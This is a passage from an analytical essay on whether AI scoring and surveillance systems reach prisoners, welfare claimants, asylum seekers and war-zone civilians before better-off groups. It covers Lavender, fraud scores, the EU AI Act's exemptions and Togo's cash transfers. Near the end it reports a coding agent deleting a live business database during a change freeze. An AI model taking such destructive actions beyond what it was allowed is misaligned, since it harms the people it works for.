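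More agencies are buying anyway. The New Orleans jail plans to monitor calls with AI (WRNO, *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications*, 2026). ICE is looking for a system that would identify detainees and the people they call (Kimery, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, 2026). The system would build voice profiles from archived calls, and ICE told possible suppliers in October that it had not decided how long to keep them (Manríquez, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*, 2026).

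Both techniques began outside prisons. Banks were recognising customers by voice in the 2010s, and call centres were already transcribing and analysing calls. But a bank customer whose voice the software rejects can answer a security question instead. Outside intelligence work, prisoners and their families may well be the first people whose private conversations a language model has searched for signs of crime.

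### Indiana's call centres

In October 2007, IBM and its partners began replacing Indiana's local welfare caseworkers with online forms and call centres, which made no predictions about claimants. The change eventually reached about two-thirds of the state's counties. The rest kept their caseworkers, so researchers had a comparison group.

The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer later used it, with records covering nearly three million people. They found that a year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent for food stamps, 24 per cent for cash assistance and 4 per cent for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Among existing recipients, the needier were more likely to drop out. This is much stronger evidence than case histories, and it doesn't depend on anyone having complained. The state could therefore have detected most of the damage within a year by comparing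 counties.

After the governor cancelled the contract in 2009, Indiana moved to a mix of call centres and local staff. The courts eventually held that IBM had breached the contract and ordered it to pay $78 million.

### How a fraud score selects people

In most newer welfare systems, staff decide who is eligible and a program chooses whom to investigate. The agency gives the program the records of past investigations, including which ones found an overpayment. The program finds facts that were more common in the overpayment cases and scores every current claimant by how closely they resemble those cases. Investigators start with the claimants who score highest.

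Suppose a city pays benefits to 30,000 people, overpays 1,500 of them and can investigate 1,000 a year. Random selection would find about 50 overpayments and put about 950 correctly paid people through an investigation. A score that tripled the success rate would find 150 overpayments and reduce the number of correctly paid people investigated to 850. But random selection spreads the investigations across all claimants, while a score may put the same correctly paid people near the top year after year, because facts such as a claimant's age and number of children change slowly.

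Rotterdam used a model like this from 2017 to 2021. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on how people presented themselves. If investigators had been harder on some groups in the past, the model would have learned to flag those groups more often. The city stopped using it after its audit office warned about bias, and journalists later obtained the model and showed how it scored people.

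Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes a much larger system in France. Since 2010 the national family benefits fund has scored recipients between zero and one, and 32 million people live in their households. Low income, unemployment, a high rent relative to income and working while disabled all raise the score. Some of these may be sensible predictors of overpayment, since people with irregular earnings have more to report and more chances to make mistakes. But they also direct investigators towards the people who can least afford a mistaken demand for repayment. Fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the scoring, and ten more have joined them. The fund published its current code in January 2026. Amnesty, a party to the case, reported no ruling as of June.

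Sweden's social insurance agency used a system to score applicants from at least 2013, and outsiders could not test it for more than a decade. In November 2024, journalists reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The data protection authority opened an investigation, and the agency shut the system down.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to score almost a million requests a year for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Its own analyses of this model and several pilot tools found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness, according to documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch (Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*). The model was still in use in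 July 2025. The department says staff make every decision about entitlement. That gives some protection against a wrong refusal, but an investigation can still delay money that someone needs for food.

A pilot can greatly overstate a tool's accuracy, as happened with an earlier British program. When the department piloted the program to flag incorrect housing benefit claims, 64 per cent of the claims it flagged were wrong. Over the next three years of ordinary use, the figure was between 34 and 37 per cent.

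### The case for scoring claimants

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 per cent of its spending on benefits, and that about two-thirds of this was due to fraud. It can't investigate every claimant, so it needs some way to choose which ones to investigate.

Leaving the choice to staff has its own dangers. In 2013 Amnesty reported that Dutch police officers were singling people out by ethnicity when they decided whom to stop, and that the practice went beyond isolated incidents. Amnesty responds that software makes old prejudices look objective, and that agencies have published very little evidence that scoring works. It wants governments to ban the practice in policing, migration and social security. Its list of failures, which includes Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, supports the point about missing evidence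 better than it supports a ban, because Amnesty chose cases that fit its definition of risk profiling, and systems that work well seldom attract investigations.

Staff review is a weak safeguard if staff seldom disagree with a program's score. Spanish police use a program to estimate the danger to women who report violent partners, and officers may raise its rating. A 2014 study found that officers left the rating unchanged 95 per cent of the time.

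Agencies also promise speed, which matters a lot to people waiting for a first payment. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked 2,449 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for it. Participants rated their preference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a public servant and an AI program that was up to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants 5.

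In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, by about six points on the scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants earned a bonus for guessing well. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views about right. Telling people that a rejected claimant could ask for a human review did not change their preferences.

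These gaps are small, the choices were hypothetical, and the data come from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that a later version of the study, with a third survey and more than 3,200 participants in all, reached the same conclusions. Officials who rely on a general opinion poll, or who sincerely try to imagine being a claimant, will therefore tend to overestimate how welcome the system is to claimants. Only a fifth of the American sample claimed benefits, so their views barely moved the average.

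### Credit, tax and the order of arrival

Whether claimants met scoring first depends on what it is compared with.

| People scored | Start | What a wrong score can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois prisoners seeking parole | 1930s | More time in prison |
| American borrowers | Late 1950s | A refused or dearer loan |
| American taxpayers | 1969 | An audit |
| Payment card holders | Early 1990s | A blocked purchase |
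| French benefit recipients | 2010 | An investigation, and perhaps a demand for repayment |
| Swedish benefit applicants | By 2013 | An investigation and a delayed payment |
| Rotterdam welfare recipients | 2017 | An investigation, and perhaps the loss of a main income |

Prisoners were the first to face both the technique and the grave stakes, whereas what welfare claimants met early was mostly a harsher use of something better-off people already knew. Lenders and tax officials were scoring ordinary people decades before the European welfare agencies in the table, and card companies were using neural networks, which learn patterns from past transactions, to spot fraud in the early 1990s. Banks and airlines had also moved millions of customers to call centres before Indiana's claimants had to use one. A customer who gave up on an airline's phone line might lose a booking, but a family in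 Indiana could lose its food stamps.

Prisoners and welfare claimants also had fewer safeguards when they encountered AI systems. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. A welfare claimant whom a fraud score selects for investigation may never learn that there was a score, because selection doesn't count as a decision about the benefit.

The American tax service had another advantage because it could reliably check what its score missed. It built the formula from audits of tens of thousands of randomly chosen returns, so it knew how often people with low scores had underpaid. Taxpayers and members of Congress disliked these audits because they were long and intrusive, and the service cancelled the next round in 1995. It began a smaller, less burdensome programme in the early 2000s.

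In 2023, researchers at Stanford and the US Treasury estimated that, under this system, the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, which is effectively a welfare benefit.

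## Civilians in war zones

Some armies use software known as decision-support systems to help choose whom and what to bomb. These systems rank people or places as possible targets, and officers decide what to do with the ranking, much as a welfare agency does with fraud scores. The best-documented are two Israeli systems, Lavender, which scores people in Gaza, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings and other sites. Most of what the public knows about their use in the war that began in October 2023 comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said.

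### From data to an air strike

The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender's method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The program starts with a few people whom intelligence staff have confirmed as militants. It looks for patterns they share in phone records, locations, payments, family ties and other surveillance data, then scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they match. Staff set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

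The score measures resemblance, so a civilian can have a high one. Frequently changing phones and addresses reportedly raises it, and families who have fled their homes do both.

Other software links the person to a phone and a house and alerts officers when he seems to be at home. Officers estimate how many civilians are in the building, and a commander decides whether to strike.

Advertisers have long used this technique to find people who resemble their existing customers. Leaked American documents from 2012 describe a program that scored the phone records of tens of millions of people in Pakistan, though it is unclear whether the scores led to any strikes. The first large-scale use of such scores to help an army choose whom to kill seems to have been against Palestinians.

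### What soldiers told journalists

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on six anonymous intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and judged the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers act on its results without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

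If this account is right, the army checked a random sample for errors before expanding the system, which few welfare or immigration agencies have done. Its commanders learned that about one in ten of the people marked had been marked by mistake, and they went ahead with the expansion.

The true error rate was probably higher. The officers said the sample tested people's affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A police officer could therefore have counted as a correct result without being a fighter. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers.

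B. also said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. If a high threshold marked 10,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a lower one added 27,000 people, 30 per cent of them wrongly, the error rate for the whole list would be about 25 per cent. The original sample would not show this increase, and none of the officers mentioned a second sample.

Lavender could lead to the wrong person even when the name was correct. According to B., most of its mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else.

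The army did not kill everyone it marked, so we cannot take 10 per cent of 37,000 and conclude that it killed 3,700 people by mistake. The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

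A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes more variation in how targets were vetted. More than a dozen people, many of them anonymous, said that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and some poorly trained soldiers used none. Some of these people may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two investigations may not be independent.

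One soldier told the Post how his unit estimated the number of civilians in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided the result by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a program showed a green light and the building went to a commander for a decision. Suppose 400 of a district's 1,000 residents have stayed, but half of them are children without phones or people whose batteries are flat. The program counts 200 people, or 20 per cent, and shows green, although the true figure is 40 per cent. The district average can also be low when one building is full of families sheltering there.

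Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor interviewed 24 soldiers over three years for a documentary. *‘NAZA’* (2026) reports that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The soldiers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Abraham had already published some of their testimony in his investigations, so the 24 may include some of the six officers who described Lavender.

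### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military says it is completely false that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. Its statement *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the statement, being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected harm to civilians from that particular attack.

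This statement sets out what the rules require, while the anonymous officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. The military has not published how long analysts spent on each target, how many suggestions they rejected or how often the suggestions were wrong. Those figures would do much to settle the dispute.

The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of a military AI centre described a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but his lecture is better evidence that the military scores people than any anonymous account.

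The military has a serious argument for using such tools. Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters who live and operate among civilians, and analysts can't read everything the surveillance collects. A program that brings the relevant facts together could prevent mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Testing this argument would require comparing the program's errors with those of analysts working without it under the same pressure, and the military has published no such comparison. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not, in his view, its quality. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, likewise concludes that the military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

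It is not clear how much of the destruction in Gaza depended on AI. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that killing on this scale could not have happened without AI. The Israeli army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. But Ben Daniel cites a newspaper account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, two days into the war, asked why the army had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government willing to do that could have destroyed much of Gaza without AI, as other armies have destroyed cities. AI may have mattered more for getting strikes approved, since officers and military lawyers wanted a named target for each strike.

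### Ukraine's invitation to weapons makers

Ukraine openly invites companies to test new weapons on its territory. In July 2025, Brave1, a state-backed agency, announced the "Test in Ukraine" programme for products including drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and AI systems. Companies send their products and train Ukrainian soldiers online, and the soldiers try the products and report back, according to Arab News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Some testing takes place at a proving ground in near-combat conditions. Applicants must supply prices, technical specifications and a "high-quality media kit", according to The Defense Post.

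Within about two weeks, 45 companies had applied to the "Test in Ukraine" initiative, according to DSEI Gateway News' *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). By May 2026, hundreds had applied and dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield, UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next Generation Drone Warfare*. Brave1's totals don't show how many of the products use AI, how many failed or whether any harmed civilians.

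The Ukrainian government consents on the country's behalf, and it has a good claim to do so because it is defending its own people. Ukrainians elected their president and parliament in 2019, although martial law had prevented new elections by the time the programme began. Individual consent is much weaker. Many soldiers are conscripts, who can't refuse a prototype the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug. Civilians near the front have no say over what flies above them, and neither do Ukrainians under Russian occupation, whom the government also claims to represent.

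Soldiers have good reason to complain about equipment that puts them in danger, whereas welfare office staff lose little when their software makes a mistake. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the few companies that had tried testing their weapons in Ukraine either learned a lot or went home because they couldn't compete, according to *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*.

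Soldiers will notice some failures more readily than others. Suppose a drone that recognises targets automatically flies 100 missions. It gets lost on 40, hits a Russian vehicle on 55 and hits a civilian car on five. The crew will know about the 40 immediately, but may record some of the five as successes if the video cuts out on impact, so the manufacturer will fix the navigation before the target recognition.

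### Language models in the wars of 2026

Public accounts of the 2026 wars often leave out what kind of AI an army used. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel describes systems that gave headquarters, pilots and ground troops the same data during the fighting in Iran and Lebanon. Such systems can work without a language model. The Washington Post was more specific in March 2026, reporting that American forces had used Anthropic's language model Claude, within Palantir's Maven targeting platform, to suggest and rank targets in Iran.

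Language models can search and summarise far more intercepted conversation than analysts can read, but they may misinterpret it. Older Israeli language software could not distinguish "watermelon" the fruit from "watermelon" the Hamas code word for a bomb. Newer models handle context much better, but an officer who sees only a fluent summary still can't tell when it is wrong.

### "Battle-tested" as a sales argument

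The journalist Antony Loewenstein argues in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) that Israel tests weapons and surveillance technology on Palestinians, and that Israeli companies then sell them abroad as battle-tested. Some of the evidence supports him. Israeli manufacturers advertise products as combat-proven. The Hermes 900 drone flew over Gaza in the 2014 war, and in 2020 the EU's border agency hired drones of the same type to watch the Mediterranean. Israel's defence exports reached a record of nearly $15 billion in 2024, during the war in Gaza.

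But the export figures are weak evidence for the thesis. Missiles, rockets and air defence made up almost half of the 2024 total, and Israel's air defences earned their reputation by intercepting attacks on Israel. Governments across Europe were also rearming because of Russia. In September 2023 Germany committed to buying the Arrow 3 missile defence system for about $3.5 billion, several weeks before its first interception in combat.

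The known order of events does not always fit the pattern of use in war zones first and sale abroad later. Mexico was buying the Israeli spyware Pegasus by 2011, and in 2016 researchers found it being used to target an activist in the United Arab Emirates. The earliest confirmed infections of Palestinian activists' phones date from 2020, although earlier ones could have gone undetected. There seems to be no public record of Israel selling Lavender or the Gospel abroad.

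Ukraine also expects its combat experience to help it sell weapons. *Build with Ukraine* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the president announced plans for ten defence export hubs abroad by the end of 2026. Ukraine limits exports to products it makes in greater numbers than it needs, according to OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026). A weapons industry can therefore profit from combat experience that a country gains by defending itself, and this profit does not depend on a population with weak recourse.

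Loewenstein's thesis is most convincing for surveillance and targeting software, which needs data about a whole population. Israel has far more of that data on Palestinians than most governments have on any population. But a foreign buyer can infer from the label "battle-tested" only that soldiers found a product useful, not how often it led them to the wrong person.

### Why errors are hard to count

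War victims have almost no legal recourse, and those who could have complained about an air strike may have been killed in it. Israel kept foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently for at least the first two years of the war, and it is a crime for Israelis to describe military technology without permission.

The two sides have moved closer on the number of dead. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 the month before, according to Ben Daniel. They still disagree on who the dead were. The ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. Known fighters would therefore be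 about 17 per cent of the dead. The true share was probably higher, since the list would omit fighters Israeli intelligence had never identified. The military disputed the figures.

Even a perfect count of dead civilians would not measure the number of software errors. If a bomb kills a family of six, several quite different sequences of events could have led to it.

| What happened | Was the software wrong? | What would show it |
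|---|---|---|
| The target was a militant at home, and the commander accepted the family's deaths | No | The strike approval |
| The target was a civilian with a high score | Yes, about who he was | The score and the intelligence behind it |
| The militant had given his phone to his brother | Yes, about whose phone it was | Phone records and interviews with relatives |
| The militant had left an hour earlier | Yes, about where he was | Location data and later sightings |

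Rescuers would find much the same rubble in each case, but a more accurate program would not have saved the first family. Errors can also disappear from the military's own figures. If Lavender wrongly gives a man a high score and officers record him as a militant after his death because of it, they count a mistaken killing as a successful strike.

### What investigators can still establish

Military investigators are in the best position to examine a strike, because they can see any AI scores, the approvals and the video. They can work quickly when they have to. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, six of whom held foreign passports. There is no public evidence that AI played a part. Within four days the military had announced that its officers had mistaken the workers for Hamas gunmen, and had dismissed two of those officers. The governments of Britain,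 Australia, Poland, Canada and the United States were all asking what had happened, a kind of pressure that few families in Gaza can count on.

Humanitarian organisations can establish who died and where, but none of their methods can reveal why an officer chose a particular house. The monitoring group Airwars collects local reports, photographs and lists of names and matches them to particular strikes. The Red Cross can raise cases directly with an army, but usually does so in confidence. Satellite images reliably show destroyed buildings, and by July 2025 they showed damage to about 78 per cent of the structures in Gaza.

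Journalists can get insiders to describe the rules, as Abraham did, or visit the places an air force bombed. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal went to the sites of 103 air strikes by the American-led coalition in northern Iraq for a 2017 investigation in The New York Times Magazine. They covered every strike they could find in three areas, whether or not anybody had complained, and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 strikes.

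## Whether weak recourse is the reason

An agency might use a new system on asylum seekers or prisoners first because they cannot object, but it might also have more ordinary reasons. Campaigners and officials offer five explanations between them. Deployers may choose people who have no effective way to object (impunity). The law may require less of deployers in these fields (exemption). The agencies' main work may be sorting people by risk, which is what prediction software does (mandate). They may hold records that others lack (data), or a service may be overloaded or not exist (need).

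| Explanation | Where new systems should appear first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impunity | Where mistakes cost the deployer least | Similar decisions get systems at the same rate, whatever the recourse |
| Exemption | Where legal duties are lightest, even if the subjects are rich | Deployment stays the same when the duties change |
| Mandate | In any body that sorts people by risk, including banks and tax offices | Risk-sorting bodies with well-off subjects adopt later |
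| Data | Where large digital records already exist | Agencies buy systems before they have usable records |
| Need | Where queues are longest or there is no service | Agencies keep expanding the systems after the queue has gone |

Weak recourse could also produce the pattern even if agencies didn't target the weak. Suppose agencies try 100 systems on people who can object effectively and 100 on people who can't. Within a year, complaints and lawsuits end 60 of the first hundred but only 20 of the second. Someone who counts the systems still in use will find 40 in the first group and 80 in the second, and may conclude that the agencies targeted the weak, although they tried the same number on each group.

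Something similar happened with an airport body scanner, which was not AI. The US Transportation Security Administration used it on airline passengers, who objected to the near-naked images it produced. The agency removed the machines from airports by mid-2013, then passed many of them on to prisons and jails. This is the reverse of the order in Doctorow's curve, since the scanners were used on travellers before prisoners.

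The explanations also overlap. Securus had seven years of prisoners' calls to train a model on because prisoners have weak rights and can't refuse to be recorded.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most informative cases are those where one organisation could use the same tool on strong and weak groups. SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, was close to such a case. It let public bodies combine up to 17 kinds of records, including those on tax, property and benefits, and flag people for investigation. Officials could have run it on any neighbourhood, but they ran it only on poorer ones. Exemption can't explain that choice, because the same law covered rich districts, and the data explanation is almost as weak. Officials expected to find more fraud in the places they chose, which is the mandate explanation. They could have tested that expectation by investigating random addresses in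 rich and poor districts. A court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020 because the law behind it did not protect privacy well enough.

The American tax service also deals with rich and poor under one statute. In 2019 its commissioner, Charles Rettig, told a senator that it audited so many people who claimed the tax credit for low-paid workers because of cost. Junior staff could do those audits by post, whereas auditing the rich took experienced examiners, and the service was short of them. But such an audit is cheap partly because the taxpayer seldom has an accountant who will argue, so a manager who only wants to save money can end up choosing people who can't contest the audit.

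Over the longer run, weak recourse explains the order in which institutions adopted risk scores less well than their duties and data do. The early adopters were parole boards, lenders and tax offices, which all sort people by risk and keep good records.

Weak recourse is better at explaining missing safeguards, such as the document check that airline passengers get but people scanned with Mobile Fortify do not. Asylum Text Analytics lacked a privacy assessment that the law required. Mackler argues that officials treated the assessment as paperwork to finish later, and that suspending systems that lack a completed one would need no new legislation. This case fits impunity better than exemption, because the duty existed but nobody could enforce it in time.

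The timing of changes in prisoners' rights doesn't clearly support weak recourse as the reason. COMPAS appeared in 1998, two years after Congress restricted prisoners' lawsuits, but prisons in England and Wales introduced OASys just after the Human Rights Act had strengthened prisoners' legal position. Prison services in both countries were probably following the same professional trend.

A deliberate experiment would need to cover many types of decision. Suppose a government picks 20 of 40 types of immigration decision at random and gives people a full right of appeal against them. Over the next five years, agencies introduce AI for two of those 20 types and six of the other 20. Even if the right of appeal had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time. More appeals would also lengthen the queues, giving agencies a greater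 need for software while reducing their impunity.

### What European law exempts

The exemption explanation is easiest to check in the European Union, because its AI Act of 2024 sets out the exemptions. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include software for hiring, marking exams, deciding benefits, policing and assessing asylum claims. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document the design and make human oversight possible. An asylum tool therefore has to meet stricter rules than most commercial software, but several exceptions weaken those rules.

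The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would not apply if a European army used a system like Lavender. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog suggests that other laws may limit this exception, and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. A police force that used one program for both terrorism and burglary would struggle to show that the program was exclusively for national security.

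Public bodies must enter most of their high-risk systems in an EU register, much of which is open to the public. Under the registration rule, the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. According to Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, the closed entries also contain less information, leaving out what data a system uses and how it works. A researcher counting first deployments would therefore find a public university's admissions software in the register, but not an immigration office's asylum software.

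Some secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler could use the details of a screening tool to evade it. Statewatch accepts secrecy for particular investigations, but thinks the public should know what methods the police have available. It also obtained a document in which a group of senior police officers says its lobbying led to "important changes" in EU governments' position, including on whether police must publish the systems they use.

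The rules on emotion recognition are the hardest to defend. The Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. At borders, the Act classes the same software as high-risk but allows it. Under the Act, a border agency could use a successor to iBorderCtrl on asylum seekers but not on its own guards. Statewatch quotes the EU's data protection supervisor, who said that the imbalance of power was the reason for the ban and that the same reasoning applies to policing and migration.

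The dates have changed since 2024.

| Systems | Original date for compliance | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, benefits, policing and asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in large EU border and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |
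| Military, defence and national security only | None | None |

The European Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on them in May 2026. The amending law is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

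These delays are weak evidence that lawmakers were favouring agencies whose subjects can't object. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the delays cover schools and employers as well as police and border guards. The official reason was that technical standards were late, which is true. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

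One rule even treats public agencies more strictly than companies. High-risk systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was in service before then, identical units that the supplier sells later are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, while other systems keep it indefinitely. A company could therefore keep using hiring software from 2027 after an asylum office had to make its own software of the same age comply.

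The exemption for large databases has more to do with the agency that runs them than with how little power the people in them have. It appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* and covers, among others, the systems that handle visa applications and asylum seekers' fingerprints. But it also covers the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which is for travellers who don't need a visa. Statewatch describes plans for that system to profile travellers for security, immigration and epidemic risks. Many of those travellers will be American and Japanese tourists.

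These exemptions cannot explain the older systems. Seven years before the Act, Germany began using dialect recognition on asylum seekers and Rotterdam began scoring welfare recipients. Earlier laws may have had gaps too, but the new exemptions can only affect what agencies do from now on. If the exemptions matter, we would expect authorities and suppliers to hurry systems into service shortly before the deadlines of August and December 2027. Researchers could detect such a rush from contracts and start dates, if they can get them for border systems.

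### Clinics in Nairobi and cash in Togo

The need explanation is most convincing where people would otherwise get little or no service. Penda Health runs 24-hour clinics across Nairobi, where staff see patients with almost any condition. It first added decision trees to its electronic records, but these produced reminders only for common conditions. It then tried an assistant based on a language model. Care improved in some ways, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the assistant still had to intervene at the right moments without giving clinicians too many alerts.

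The next version, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and checked the clinician's notes in the background during a visit. It showed a green light if it found nothing wrong, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one. The clinician had to look at a red alert before going on, but still made the decision. Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the assistant with those who did not. In a sample of 5,666 visits reviewed by doctors, clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

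It is less clear that patients recovered better. At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI also helped to study its own model, so it had an interest in the result. But the reviewing doctors looked for errors whether or not anyone had complained, so the study did not rely on patients to notice a wrong diagnosis, which most of them could not have done.

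In 2020 Togo's government wanted to get money quickly to people who had lost their income in the pandemic, but it had no register showing who was poor. Its Novissi programme began by paying informal workers in and around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations listed on the electoral roll. To reach rural areas, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of academic researchers. They used satellite images and other data to find the 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative districts. A model then estimated the daily spending of each phone subscriber in those cantons from patterns in their calls, texts and mobile payments. People with an estimate below $1.25 a day could receive monthly payments through their phones.

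Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed several thousand people by phone, trained the model on their answers and measured how often it missed someone poor. They published the results in *Nature* in 2022. The model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than methods based on a full household register would have, but Togo had no such register. It still missed roughly half of the people it was meant to reach. The government would not have learned this from complaints, because a villager who gets no payment can't tell whether the model made a mistake or she didn't qualify.

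Need explains both cases better than impunity does. The Togo case also counts against the data explanation, since the government turned to phone records because it lacked records of its own. But careful evaluation doesn't prove that need was the only motive. A company may also find it easier or cheaper to run a study in Nairobi than in Boston.

Governments also partly control how much they need these systems. Mackler reports that ICE has hired 13 companies to trace immigrants, each of which may receive up to 50,000 cases a month. Nobody could trace that many people without software, but the government decided how many to look for. A stricter test of need is whether an agency would give up the system if the queue disappeared, or if a sample showed that the system made more mistakes than the staff it replaced.

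### Well-off customers who went first

Consumer technology is the strongest counterexample to the claim that new AI generally starts with the powerless. A Pew Research Center survey found that by early 2025 about half of American adults with a degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school. Professional programmers, who are generally well paid, were among the first workers to hand whole tasks to AI agents.

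Wealthy motorists were among the first people to risk their lives by relying on driving software every day. In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and brakes on main roads, to owners of a car that cost about $70,000 or more. The following May a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry that was crossing the road. American regulators opened an investigation within two months, but Tesla did not recall its cars over Autopilot's safeguards until December 2023, when it recalled about two million.

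Complaints from customers like these can bring quick results. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live business database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. Lemkin described this to his large following on social media, and within days Replit's chief executive had apologised and announced new safeguards. The case supports Doctorow's remark that powerful people get results when they complain, but it counts against his conclusion that companies must therefore start with the powerless.

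These examples refute the broad claim about new AI, but they are much weaker evidence against a narrower claim about systems that an organisation imposes on other people. A company selling to the people who will use its product looks for customers with money, so the product should reach richer people first, rather than those least able to hold the company to account. A company can also impose risks on people who are not its customers. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman standing beside a parked car in Florida. Her family could sue, but it took until 2025 for a jury to order Tesla to pay them and her injured companion about $243 million.

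### How far anyone can show intent

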